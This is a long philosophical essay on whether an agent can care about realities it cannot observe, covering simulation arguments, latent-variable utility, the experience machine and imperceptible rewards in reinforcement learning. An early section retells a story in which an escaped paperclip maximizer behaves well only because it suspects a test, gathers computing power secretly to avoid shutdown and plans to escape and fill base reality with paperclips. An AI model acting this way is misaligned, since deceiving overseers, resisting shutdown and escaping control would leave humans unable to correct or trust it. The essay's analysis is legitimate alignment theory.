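# Caring about unobservable outer realities: can a utility function target worlds the agent cannot perceive?

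## The paranoid paperclip maximizer and the question it raised

An agent's goals usually concern the world it perceives. But an agent might suspect that this world is a simulation, a computation running inside a larger world it cannot see. The idea that people might be in this position is called the simulation hypothesis. If the agent were right, a goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible" would have at least two readings. It could refer to paperclips in the world the agent perceives, or to paperclips in the larger world, which the agent has never observed and may never observe. The second reading raises the question of whether an agent can care about a reality it cannot perceive, and whether caring about it could change what the agent does.

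Paperclips are the standard example because almost nobody thinks they matter. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent as one that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. The agent scores a history of the universe by multiplying the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, so one paperclip that lasts ten hours is worth ten that last an hour. The agent need not be all-knowing, since it only has to compare actions whose consequences it has worked out and prefer the one it expects to yield more. A separate reference entry, also titled *Paperclip maximizer*, says the example is meant to show that a system can be very good at achieving its ends without sharing any human values, and would then be almost as dangerous as one with malevolent designers. The definition covers the lifetime of "the universe", which works well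 as long as there is only one universe the term could refer to.

### An escaped AI that doubts its escape

In August 2022, a short story circulated among people who discuss AI risk. Its narrator is a paperclip maximizer that has escaped from the computers where humans built it but is not sure the escape was real.

The AI narrator inspects its own code and the machines it was developed on. It learns that its creators love to test it and are more powerful than it is, at least for now. They also love nested boxes, such as a program package inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) inside a rented cloud service. The AI infers from this habit that the apparently real world might be another box, perhaps one of many, and that its creators might still be watching.

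The AI next considers its own survival, because it must keep running to make paperclips. If the world is a box, the greatest danger is that its creators will switch it off for failing a test. The creators presumably don't want the AI to kill them, so they would probably test how it treats the humans in the box, who are models of them. The AI therefore decides to kill nobody until it knows whether it is in a box. Waiting would lose it few paperclips, because human bodies contain few useful atoms and it can convert them later.

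The AI then decides that letting someone die is hardly different from killing them, so it must save as many people as it can. It also needs a lot of computing power to discover the true nature of its world, and it must gather that power secretly, because humans who noticed might panic and destroy themselves in a nuclear war. Suddenly making everyone immortal would also reveal the AI, so it plans a secret afterlife instead. Tiny paperclips in every brain will copy the mind, and at death the person will move to a virtual world. The AI also plans to bring back everyone who has ever lived, which it counts as saving billions of lives, and to give them all an honest account of their situation and a fairly free choice of future. One option is a private, infinite virtual world running on a planet-sized computer, provided the computer is shaped like a paperclip. Finally, the AI will leave the box,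 with any humans who want to come, and fill base reality with paperclips.

The hope that an indifferent AI might spare people for its own reasons was not new. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text for future systems to read, is based on the same idea. It aims to persuade a paperclip maximizer that preserving humanity is in the maximizer's interest.

### What readers objected to

One reader questioned the step from not killing people to rescuing them. Humans see a huge difference between taking a life and failing to prevent a death, and their view is what matters because the AI does not value human lives and only wants to pass a test. Another reader doubted the need for secrecy, since humans do not use nuclear weapons at the slightest provocation, and an AI with nanotechnology could get rid of the weapons, or put every human in a padded box and ignore the confusion. A third wondered whether an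 agent with every relevant fact about a plan could ever be 100% sure of success. The answer would affect how readily it attempts anything that might get it turned off forever.

Those objections are mostly about the plot. A more damaging reply accepts the AI's suspicion that its world is a simulation, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The simulation's makers would have vast computing power and evidently tolerate a great deal of simulated suffering, so there is little reason to think they would reward kindness to simulated humans. They would also be unlikely to leave the AI a way out. The physics of their world is probably different, and there may be no iron in it. If there is none, and a paperclip must be at least 90% iron, then no paperclips can exist there, and the AI may as well assume that its own world is the base level and make paperclips here. This depends heavily on the definition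 of a paperclip. If anything that holds sheets of paper together counts, the AI might still find something to make in the outside world.

Another reader asked why a paperclip maximizer would care about paperclips in some hypothetical other reality over those in the reality where it finds itself. The discussion also covered Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous reward should govern how one lives. But in this case the AI has no particular reason to think that any of its choices would have a specific effect outside its reality, so it can ignore the outside altogether.

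One person objected that a few humans take the simulation hypothesis seriously and report caring about what happens in base reality, sometimes called the basement. The caring seems faint, and the objector had never heard of anyone changing their life plans over it. Still, if we could work out why those people care at all, we might learn something about whether an AI would.

The commenter who gave the main reply found it very hard to imagine a training method that produces agents who care more about a hypothetical outside than about the feedback that shaped them. An agent that cared only about the outer reality, with no evidence that it exists or of how many layers there are, would be "probably hopelessly incoherent". The commenter thought that a conditional goal of maximising paperclips in the outermost reality the agent can perceive or influence "may be sane", but conceded that it leaves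 open how much effort should go into making paperclips now, preparing better conditions for making them later, or looking for outer realities and influencing them to prefer more paperclips. These remarks are a few sentences in a comment thread with almost no argument, so they are better treated as questions than as findings.

### Containers and simulations

The story's narrator treats a virtual machine and a simulated universe as the same thing at different scales, but some readers disagreed. One objected that Docker, the packaging software the narrator mentions, is just a box, whereas a virtual world that could withstand a superintelligence's scrutiny is really hard to make and beyond present technology. The reader compared the narrator to a cat owner who notices that the cat likes cardboard boxes and concludes that it has trapped its owner in a box with a pocket dimension inside. A more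 useful comment was that containers limit a system's effect on the world, while in a simulation the system's perception is the world.

A container restricts what an agent can reach within the world it shares with its makers. An AI in a virtual machine runs on chips in the same universe as everyone else, and the iron outside its container is ordinary iron. Escaping would extend its reach without changing what "paperclip" or "universe" means, so even a maximizer with no interest in other realities would have good reason to escape.

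In a simulation, something else generates everything the agent perceives. An agent that left one would arrive in a different reality, possibly with different matter and different laws, where its goal may no longer clearly apply. The puzzle about unobservable realities arises only in this case. The evidence also differs. If the AI knows that its makers like containers, it can infer something about their taste for testing and a little about whether they would use simulations if they could, but very little about whether they can.

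The point about present technology is limited, though, because a simulation in this sense need not be a whole universe. A simple program whose only input is the screen of a video game is already in a simulation, and its outer reality is our world. How hard a simulation is to build depends on how closely its inhabitant can examine it.

### Which paperclips count

A small example helps to fix the vocabulary. An agent has two options. It can convert everything within reach into paperclips at once, humans included, which yields 100 paperclips. Or it can cooperate with the humans, which yields only 60, but if the world turns out to be a simulation, the makers will reward the agent by letting it make 1,000 paperclips in their own world. (The numbers are purely illustrative.)

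The agent's world-model is its representation of what exists and how it all behaves, including things the agent never observes. Here the model includes the possibility of makers outside the agent's world. Whether they exist is a latent variable, something the agent infers or assumes but does not observe. The agent's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it has evidence. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to being in a simulation, and no evidence changes that.

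Each reality in the possible nest is a layer. The agent's observations come from its own layer. An outer reality is any layer that contains the simulation of the agent's layer. The outermost or base reality, if there is one, is the layer that no other layer simulates.

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent prefers the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The outcomes can be states of the world rather than the agent's impressions of it, and this distinction matters even when no simulation is involved. In a familiar variant of the paperclip example, an AI has instructions to make exactly one million paperclips. It may never stop checking, because there is always some chance that it hallucinated the paperclips or remembers them falsely.

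None of this settles which layer's paperclips go into the count. There are four candidates:

- An own-layer goal counts only what happens in the agent's own layer.
- An all-layers goal adds up what happens in every layer.
- An outermost-only goal counts only what happens in the layer that is in fact outermost, whether or not the agent perceives it.
- An outermost-perceivable goal counts only what happens in the outermost layer the agent can perceive or influence.

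With the own-layer goal, the agent compares 100 paperclips with 60 and converts everything, whatever it believes about simulations. With the all-layers goal, converting is still worth 100, but cooperating is worth 160 (60 plus a 10% chance of 1,000). With the outermost-only goal, converting is worth 90, because the 100 paperclips don't count if the world is a simulation, and cooperating is worth 154 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000). Both of these agents spare the humans. If the prior fell to 2%, they would convert everything instead, because converting would be worth 100 against 80 for the all-layers agent and 98 against about 79 for the outermost-only agent. The outermost-perceivable agent reasons like the outermost-only one if a mere chance of release already counts as influence over the makers' world, and like the own-layer one if it doesn't.

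The example leaves out the off switch, which is important to the story. Suppose the makers of a simulation would offer no reward, but would shut the agent down before it could convert anything. Converting would then be worth 100 paperclips only if the world is real. An own-layer agent would also cooperate once it thought a simulation more than 40% likely, to protect its 60 paperclips. So the narrator's caution doesn't require it to care about the outer world, although its plan to fill base reality with paperclips does.

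### Four meanings of "sensible"

Whether a goal about an outer reality is sensible could mean several things, and the comments on the story tend to run them together.

It could mean that the goal is consistent under the axioms of rational choice, which constrain the pattern of an agent's preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates these axioms, and would keep paying small sums to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C again.

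Another worry is that the goal may not refer to anything definite. If the nest of simulations goes on forever, "the outermost reality" might refer to nothing, just as an endless plain has no edge. The reader who asked about iron had a related difficulty in mind, since it may be unclear what would count as a paperclip under different physics.

A goal can pass both of these tests and still be useless for making decisions. For example, someone may hope that a friend they lost touch with decades ago is doing well. The hope is clear, but there may be nothing they can do about it. According to the objection from Pascal's wager, the AI might likewise care about the outside, but its caring would not favour any action over another.

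Another question is whether the goal is learnable, meaning that training or experience could give an agent this goal rather than a similar one that fits everything it has seen equally well. An unlearnable goal would not thereby be shown to be irrational, because a programmer might write by hand a goal that no training process would produce.

The charge of hopeless incoherence could therefore mean that the outer-reality agent has inconsistent preferences, that its goal refers to nothing definite, or that the agent cannot use the goal to decide what to do. The reasons given were that the agent lacks evidence that the outer reality exists and does not know how many layers there are. These reasons give some support to the second and third readings but very little to the first, because an agent can consistently prefer that something go well if it exists without knowing whether it does.

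## Preferring things one will never observe

People often want things to be true that they can never check. An anonymous donor may want strangers in another country to have clean water, and never learn whether anyone dug the well. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth builds on preferences like this in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about what it would take for an AI to learn what a person values. He values the happiness of people he will never meet, so his values depend on facts he will never know. More time to think would not reveal those facts, because he lacks the data even in principle. More photographs might not reveal them either, since a person smiling in a photograph may be happy or may be hiding unhappiness.

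In a later review of the essay, Wentworth adds another example. Suppose you pay someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You would be unhappy to learn that they had left your name off, but if a technician removed the plaque at the last minute, you might never find out. Nothing in the mathematics requires that we ever know our utility, though we tend to think of it as something we will know later.

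His strangest example is the happiness of ghosts. Someone who cares about ghosts wants them to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be enough. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would satisfy this person, because it is unclear what the preference refers to, but that doesn't make the preference inconsistent. One commenter pointed out that "if ghosts exist, I want them to be happy" can be true of someone who is sure that they don't. A preference about an outer reality can be conditional in the same way.

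### The spaceship beyond the horizon

Most of these facts happen to go unobserved, but somebody could observe them by visiting the well or inspecting the plaque before launch. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky describes a case in which physics makes observation impossible.

Yudkowsky starts with a single photon, sent towards one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, eventually nobody on Earth will be able to interact with the photon, even in principle. The photon presumably still exists after that, since no known law of physics makes photons vanish when they get too far from us, and anyone who thinks they vanish has to add one. Yudkowsky appeals here to Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that penalises a hypothesis for the length of the computer program needed to describe it, but not for the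 memory the program uses. A billion extra galaxies that follow the same equations therefore add no penalty, while an extra law about vanishing photons does. He calls the photon an implied invisible, because its existence follows from laws that we have tested in other ways. He contrasts this with an additional invisible, which is something unseen that no tested law implies.

Nobody cares about the photon, so Yudkowsky replaces it with a spaceship that travels at nearly the speed of light to a faraway supercluster, where its passengers set up a colony. By the time they arrive, the expansion of the universe will prevent them from ever sending a message back. He asks whether the launch is worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who will live there. Someone who thought the ship would blink out of existence on the way would have no reason to build it. So whether people launch the ship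 can depend on a belief that makes no difference to what anyone on Earth will observe afterward. Yudkowsky returns to the ship in *The Fabric of Real Things*, where he argues that its continued existence is true but untestable, and that a belief can therefore be meaningful without making any difference to the senses.

One reader objected that someone who thinks the universe ends at the limits of possible interaction expects the same experiences as someone who doesn't, so there is nothing to argue about. Another replied with the example of a sealed box programmed to torture a person for fifty years and then destroy all the evidence. Nobody would observe the torture, but most people would pay a lot to stop someone from building the box. I find that reply convincing as a point about values, although it does not settle what it means for an unobservable thing to exist.

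A different comment explains why the ship is such a good example. When the ship launches, you can affect the colony, but the colony can never affect any later version of you.

The spaceship is only partly comparable to an outer reality. Well-tested physics implies that the colony will exist if the ship arrives, and we also know from it roughly how a launch leads to a colony. No tested law implies that our universe is a simulation, so the simulation's makers are closer to an additional invisible. Yudkowsky advises leaving additional invisibles at their prior probability and being suspicious of keeping track of them at all. He admits that exotic cases could break this rule in theory, such as undetectable demons who will torture a vast number of people if you say a certain word, but he can't think of a case where it fails in practice. The spaceship example shows that it can be reasonable to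 care about what one will never observe, but it doesn't establish how probable an outer reality is or whether an agent knows how to affect it.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had already made a similar point without any physics in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). He imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain while you float in a tank. You could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and while in the tank you would think it was all really happening. Every two years you would come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

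Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things rather than only feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world no deeper than what people can construct.

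People might refuse for other reasons. *What we learn from the experience machine*, a 2011 chapter on the passage, compares it to a Rorschach test because readers find such different arguments in it. Nozick's second example, from 1989, is easier to interpret. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics only pretend to admire it. His wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never discovers any of this and dies happy. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, even though it feels the same from the inside as a life in which the admiration and love are real. Nozick's explanation is that "we care about what is actually the case".

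He also considers a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, so that people in the tank at least share a world. He finds this less objectionable, though he still objects to it. This version is the closest to a simulated universe, and it may partly explain why some people say they care about base reality. But Nozick values a person's connection with reality, whereas an agent that wants base reality full of paperclips might not care whether it has any such connection, as long as the paperclips are there. His examples are relevant to such an agent because they show that a preference can distinguish between two situations that look exactly the same to the person in them.

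### Utility over latent variables

Wentworth turns these everyday cases into a simple model. A person has a causal model of the world, which is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Call all the variables together X. The person chooses the action with the highest value of

E[u(X)],

the expected utility given what the person has observed and what they decide to do.

Most of the variables in X are latent. A person's eyes receive light, from which the person infers trees, cars and other people. This inference is always incomplete, since even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Utility is still mostly a function of these inferred things, because people care far more about trees and other people than about patterns of light.

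The function u applies to the true values of the latent variables. E[u(X)] is only the person's estimate of how good things are, which they need in order to choose, and raising that estimate doesn't necessarily improve the world. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person would much prefer a world without it but doesn't notice it in the pictures, and gives low rankings only to worlds in which mass graves appear in the news. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news, because it has learned what raises the person's estimate rather than what the person values.

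A person can have a utility function over the whole world without being able to evaluate it, because a decision only requires comparing options. Suppose that total utility is a sum with one term for each person on Earth, and that a choice affects only your neighbour. Every other term is the same whatever you choose, so you only need to compare the values of your neighbour's term under each option. Wentworth can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger, because almost nothing he does has a predictable effect there.

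The pointers problem, which gives Wentworth's essay its title, arises when someone else, such as an AI with a different world-model, tries to help a person. The helper has to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in the person's model. "Tree" presumably corresponds to a repeating pattern that even an alien would recognise, and "ghost" probably corresponds to nothing.

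### What the axioms require

Does an agent like this obey the rules of consistent choice? The usual rules, from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, apply to preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Yudkowsky's ship example, suppose a thriving colony is worth 100, staying at home 40 and a failed colony 0.

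- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility meets this condition because it can compare any two numbers.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences never run in a circle. A ranking by numbers can't do so either.
- Continuity: if staying at home falls between the other two outcomes, then there is some chance of a thriving colony at which the agent is indifferent between launching and staying. Here it is 40%.
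- Independence: if the agent prefers launching to staying, then it also prefers a coin flip between launching and some third option to a coin flip between staying and that same third option. Mixing the same thing into both sides of an average does not reverse their order.

The colonists' silence doesn't affect any of this, because an outcome in these axioms is just a way things might turn out, and the proofs never assume that anybody finds out which one occurred. The agent does need to give every outcome a number, and the averages have to be finite. An all-layers goal could fail the second condition if the nest of simulations never ended. Where both conditions hold, a preference about an outer reality is as consistent as a preference about something the agent will observe.

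Some decision theorists, including Leonard Savage, have treated preferences as dispositions to choose. On that view, observability might matter because nobody can settle a bet on an outcome that nobody will ever learn, a point Wentworth himself makes. But the agent can still choose between a ship with a 90% chance of arriving safely and one with a 60% chance. It has to be able to tell the ships apart when it chooses, but it doesn't have to see either arrive.

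Requiring that goals be conclusively checkable would also rule out too much, including the goal of eating an ice cream. *Locality of goals* suggests measuring how far a goal reaches beyond the system that has it by how far away one would have to look to check whether the system had achieved it. A commenter replied that if your goal were to eat an ice cream with certainty, you could search everywhere you will ever be able to reach and still not be sure you had eaten one, because a skilled magician or a virtual reality machine might have fooled you.

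### Averaging out the unseen

So far the model favours the agent that cares about an outer reality. But a comment under *The Pointers Problem* uses the same model to derive a result that seems to make this caring redundant.

Divide the variables into three groups: what the agent observes (o), what it does (a) and everything latent (l). The utility function u(o, a, l) depends on all three. Now define a new function that depends only on the first two:

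u′(o, a) = the sum, over every possible l, of P(l given o and a) × u(o, a, l).

In words, u′ is the utility the agent expects once it knows its observations and actions but not the latent facts. An agent that maximises u′ makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises u. The u agent evaluates an option by averaging u over everything it is unsure of, which it can do in two stages. It first holds the observations and actions fixed and averages over the latent facts, which gives u′. It then averages u′ over the observations it might make. The u′ agent performs only the second stage, so both agents give each option the same score.

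Suppose an agent with an all-layers goal must choose between two actions. Action A makes 10 paperclips here. Action B makes 8 here and has a 0.3 chance of making another 10 in an outer reality, though the agent will never learn whether those 10 exist. The expected total is 10 for A and 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 11 for B, so the agent chooses B. A second agent has no concept of outer realities, only a table that lists 10 for A and 11 for B, and it also chooses B. The 11 in its table can't be an actual count of paperclips, because B produces either 8 or 18.

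A sceptic could argue from this that if a goal about an unseen world produces the same behaviour as a goal about observations and actions, talk of unseen worlds may add nothing. The commenter who discussed ice cream made a similar argument about goals in general, claiming that there are no real goals about the environment and that the phrase is shorthand for goals about a system's inputs, outputs and internal state.

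### When the world-model changes

The two agents only match as long as the probabilities behind u′ stay the same. Suppose that the first agent discovers a mistake in the reasoning that led it to 0.3, and corrects the figure to 0.1. B is now worth 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9, and the agent switches to A. The agent with the table still has an 11 beside B, because the old probability went into the table and nobody has recalculated it. It keeps choosing B. (The switch comes at a probability of 0.2, where both actions are worth 10.)

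If the change came from ordinary evidence, the two agents would still choose alike, because u′ depends on observations as well as actions. Suppose the original model already included a clue that the agent has an even chance of seeing. The probability of the outer paperclips is 0.1 with the clue and 0.5 without it, which averages to 0.3. A complete table would then have two entries for B, 9 for agents that see the clue and 13 for agents that don't. Both agents would choose A after seeing the clue. Both would also give up as much as half a paperclip to check for the clue before choosing, since checking raises their expected total from 11 to 11.5.

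The two agents behave differently when the model changes in a way it did not already allow for. The agent might find an error in its calculations or think of a new hypothesis, or its designers might replace its world-model with a better one. The two can also behave differently when a new option appears. If someone offers an action C that makes 8 paperclips here and has a 0.3 chance of making 20 outside, the first agent can work out that C is worth 14, but the table has no entry for C.

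How often this happens depends on how much of the agent's thinking we count as its fixed starting point. In her review of *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that a person who is still learning either has no fixed world-model or has one that is best regarded as a prior. An ideal agent whose prior covered every hypothesis would never have to revise it in an unforeseen way, so a complete table would always be enough. No real agent has such a prior, and the table would be impossibly large anyway.

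Robotics has a standard version of the same construction. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) study agents that can't directly observe which state they are in. In one example, an agent moves along a row of four cells, one of which is the goal. The other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts by giving the three identical cells equal probability, and after two moves east without seeing the goal, it gives the rightmost cell a probability of 0.736. Suppose that being in that cell were worth 10 and being anywhere else were worth nothing. One can then treat the agent's beliefs as its state and assign this belief a reward of 7.36.

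The researchers observe that the agent now seems to get its reward merely for believing that it is in a good place. They reply that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so 7.36 is the average reward the agent can expect. The reply is right, but the equivalence depends on the model being correct. If the wheels slip more often than the model assumes, both the 0.736 and the 7.36 are wrong. An agent that cares about its actual position then has a reason to correct them, whereas an agent that only wanted the belief would not.

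### Whether equal choices mean equal goals

The sceptic could still insist that before any revision, there is no fact about which of the two goals an agent has. This relies on reading an agent's goals off its choices, an idea philosophers have long argued about, usually in connection with representation theorems. A typical theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility, with one set of probabilities and essentially one utility function. The theorem alone does not establish that these are the person's real beliefs and desires.

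Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that this does not follow. Representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes swaps his beliefs and desires for Moriarty's but keeps all his old preferences between options. The theorem gives the same description of him before and after, although his beliefs and desires have changed. To rule out such cases, we need a further assumption that links the representation to what is actually in someone's head. If that assumption is an empirical claim, they argue, the evidence doesn't support it. If we make it true by definition, we have only given "belief" and "desire" new meanings, and have no reason to think they match what we wanted to know about.

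This argument applies well to the agent with the table. The function u′ represents the first agent's choices, but that does not show that u′ is the agent's goal, just as the bank machine's politeness does not show that it has a work ethic.

A more radical sceptic might answer that u and u′ are two notations for one state of mind, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two notations for one temperature. The philosopher Lyle Zynda defended a view like this about degrees of belief, on which only the features shared by every representation of a person's preferences are real. On this view, there is a fact about whether someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards facts we need to explain behaviour. You would quickly choose to bet on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on a president being an alien, but would hesitate between two politicians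 who are about equally unlikely to be aliens. The size of the difference between your degrees of belief helps explain how long you take to decide. One can defend the distinction between u and u′ in the same way, because it explains why one agent switches to A after the correction and the other doesn't.

The sceptic can fairly point out that switching is also behaviour. If we count everything an agent would do under every possible revision of its model, behaviour does distinguish these two agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *Locality of goals* discusses, takes roughly this position about thermostats. A simple thermostat would work just as well if we connected it to a water tank, so there is little reason to think its goal is about heat. As we add cameras and general reasoning, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one is left, though Dennett adds that in principle there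 is always more than one. On this view, an agent that recalculates its choices whenever it learns more about a possible outer reality has a better claim to care about that reality than an agent with a table.

Meacham and Weisberg's argument also has limits here. Much of their evidence comes from experiments on people, who violate expected utility theory in well-known ways, but a designed agent might not. We may also be able to inspect a program to see whether it stores a world-model and a goal defined over that model, or only a list of scores. And if equal choices don't prove that two agents have equal goals, then an AI's choice of B also doesn't prove that it cares about an outer reality.

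Even an observer who saw every choice the agent could make might be unable to determine its goal. Suppose a third agent gives the outer paperclips a probability of only 0.1, but values each of them three times as much as a paperclip here. It scores B at 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 11, just like the first agent. If the uncertainty were about tomorrow's weather, we could separate probability from value by offering a bet that yields local paperclips if it rains, but nobody could settle a bet on an outer reality that leaves no trace here. As long as no evidence bears on whether that reality exists, and no local paperclips depend on it, the agents' choices reveal only the product of the probability and the value. An observer couldn't tell whether an agent thinks the outside is likely and cares about it moderately, or thinks it unlikely and cares about it a great deal.

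## Goals that no experiment can check

When an outer reality leaves no trace, an observer can't tell how much an agent cares about it. The agent itself may never find out whether its actions benefit that reality. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, is a convenient setting for studying this problem. Normally the agent receives a reward after every action, so it always knows how well it is doing. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) drops this assumption and works out what the agent can still learn.

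Her first example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but she could check by travelling there or paying someone to carry out a survey. Now suppose Alice cares instead about the happiness of a Flying Spaghetti Monster (the deity of a parody religion), and that the world behaves in exactly the same way whether or not the monster exists and however it is feeling. The monster's happiness is an untestable reward, meaning that it depends on a difference no experiment open to Alice could reveal.

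Caring about the monster doesn't violate any axiom of rational choice. The difficulty is that Alice can't learn how to help it.

### Two buttons and a blank screen

Kosoy's simplest example has two actions, which we can picture as pressing a left or right button. One button puts the world in a good state, worth 1 per round, and the other in a bad state, worth 0. The agent doesn't know which button is which. The world starts in a neutral state worth ½, and after that its state depends only on the last button pressed, so no mistake is permanent. The agent knows exactly what each state is worth, but its screen is blank in every state.

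Suppose the agent thinks each button equally likely to be the good one. Pressing either button then has an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Alternating between them, or following any other schedule, also gives an expected ½ per round, because the blank screen never changes the odds. An agent that knew which button was good would press it every time and get 1 per round.

Kosoy's figures imply even odds, though she doesn't state them. If the agent were 90% confident in the left button, it should always press left and expect 0.9 per round. An untestable reward can therefore favour one action over another. But the agent will never improve on its initial guess, because even after a million rounds it is as unsure as it was at the start.

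An agent can do well without feedback if its knowledge comes from somewhere else. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that an agent that optimally pursues goals about the underlying states of the world must in effect know how likely each action is to lead to each state, even if it can't observe the states at all. Such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. A designer who knew which button was good could build an agent like this, but the agent could not have learned which button was good from a blank screen.

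### What averaging hides

Learning theorists measure this kind of failure by regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent can expect and the reward a reference agent would get if it knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy averages regret over the agent's prior and uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n rounds away counts for γⁿ of its value. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards.

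In the button example with even odds, the agent's expected total is

½ + ½γ + ½γ² + … = ½ × 1/(1 − γ).

The reference agent also gets ½ in the opening round, but then gets 1 in every later round:

½ + γ + γ² + … = ½ + γ/(1 − γ).

The regret is the difference, γ/(2(1 − γ)). If γ is 0.9, the agent expects 5, the reference agent 9.5, and the regret is 4.5. If γ is 0.99, the totals are 50 and 99.5, and the regret is 49.5. To compare the two cases, we multiply by 1 − γ, which gives the average regret per round. This is 0.45 in the first case and 0.495 in the second, and it approaches ½ as the agent looks further ahead. In a learnable problem it would approach zero, because the reward lost to early mistakes would be spread over more good rounds.

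"Learnable" here means that an agent that already has a goal can learn how to achieve it. This differs slightly from its meaning in the list of ways a goal can be sensible, where it meant that training could give an agent a particular goal.

Kosoy also considers averaging out the unseen part of the reward, as the function u′ does, and confirms that this preserves expected utility. In the button example, the averaged reward is always ½, the same as the agent's expected value for the real reward.

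Regret changes, however, if we score the reference agent with the averaged reward. We tell this agent which button is good and it presses that button every time, but it gets only ½ per round because the average was calculated from the original even odds. With γ at 0.9 it earns 5, the same as the ignorant agent, so the regret is zero. By this measure the ignorant agent has nothing left to learn, even though it is losing almost half of what it could have earned.

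The averaged reward is good enough for an agent that only has to choose based on its present beliefs. To find out whether more experience would help it, we need the original reward, including the part the agent can't see.

### Rewards that leave a trace

A faint signal makes the problem learnable. Suppose a click follows the good state 60% of the time and the bad state 40% of the time. In 100 presses of one button, the agent should hear about 60 clicks if it is the good button and about 40 if it isn't. If the agent judges the button by whether it heard more or fewer than 50, it will pick the wrong button about 2% of the time. It keeps hearing clicks as it works, so its remaining doubt shrinks and its average regret approaches zero.

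Kosoy thinks the original example goes wrong because it attaches rewards to states that are only labels in a model. She proposes attaching them to "instrumental states", which are defined entirely by what the agent would observe. For each action, an instrumental state specifies the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that would follow it. Two states that give the same predictions for every possible course of action are the same instrumental state. With a blank screen, the good state and the bad state are therefore one instrumental state and must have the same reward, but the click makes them two different instrumental states.

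If an agent can press left or right and then either hears a click or doesn't, an instrumental state that looks one step ahead is a point in a square. The point's two coordinates are the probabilities of a click after pressing left and after pressing right. Looking further ahead adds more probabilities. An instrumental state that looks ahead forever completely describes an environment from the agent's point of view.

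A reward defined on these states also has to be affine, which means that the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the rewards:

R(px + (1 − p)y) = pR(x) + (1 − p)R(y).

To see why, suppose a third state is followed by a click exactly 50% of the time. The agent can't distinguish this from a fair coin toss between the good state and the bad state, which also gives a click probability of ½ × 60% + ½ × 40% = 50%. The coin toss has an expected reward of ½, so the third state must be worth ½ as well. Otherwise, the reward would depend on whether a coin toss had taken place, which no experiment could reveal.

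The last condition is continuity, which here means that a difference the agent would notice only in the very distant future can change the reward only slightly.

An experiment is a plan of action that is certain to end in any environment, together with a rule that scores what the agent observed along the way. Kosoy's first theorem is that the average score of any experiment with bounded scores is a continuous affine reward, and that every continuous affine reward is the average score of some experiment.

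In the experiment for the clicks, the agent listens for one round and scores 3 if it hears a click and −2 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 in the good state and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 in the bad state, so it equals the reward in each state, though no single score does. Kosoy shows that scores between −2 and 2 are enough for rewards that stay between 0 and 1 in every possible instrumental state. The click reward goes outside that range, since a state that always clicked would be worth 3. For more complicated rewards, the proof combines a short experiment that gives a rough estimate with longer ones that correct it. The agent chooses at random which of them to carry out, so it is certain to finish eventually.

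Kosoy also considers a wider class of rewards, which can depend on the agent's history as well as on the current instrumental state. The agent can estimate these only if it remembers that history. The averaged reward belongs to this class because it depends only on the history. She prefers the narrower class as a model of goal-directed behaviour, because for any behaviour one can invent a reward on histories that makes it optimal. We therefore learn very little about whether an agent is trying to achieve anything by finding that it maximises such a reward.

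### The cost of looking

The experiment estimates the reward of the world's state when the experiment began, and it may ruin that state in the process. Kosoy's illustration is a paperclip maximiser with a closed box full of scrap metal. Levers outside the box control mechanical arms that can bend the metal into paperclips, and the sounds from inside give some clue to what is happening. Mice in the box also cause havoc. The agent can open a shutter and look through a window, but while the shutter is open it can't control the arms, which thrash about and wreck whatever it has made. If it wants paperclips, it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, even though it then can't see them.

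The agent usually cannot see the paperclips in the box, but its goal is still testable. It can try a sequence of levers, open the shutter to see the result, and, if the sequence worked, repeat it with the shutter closed. The agent ruins a few batches while learning, but it can then make many paperclips that it never sees.

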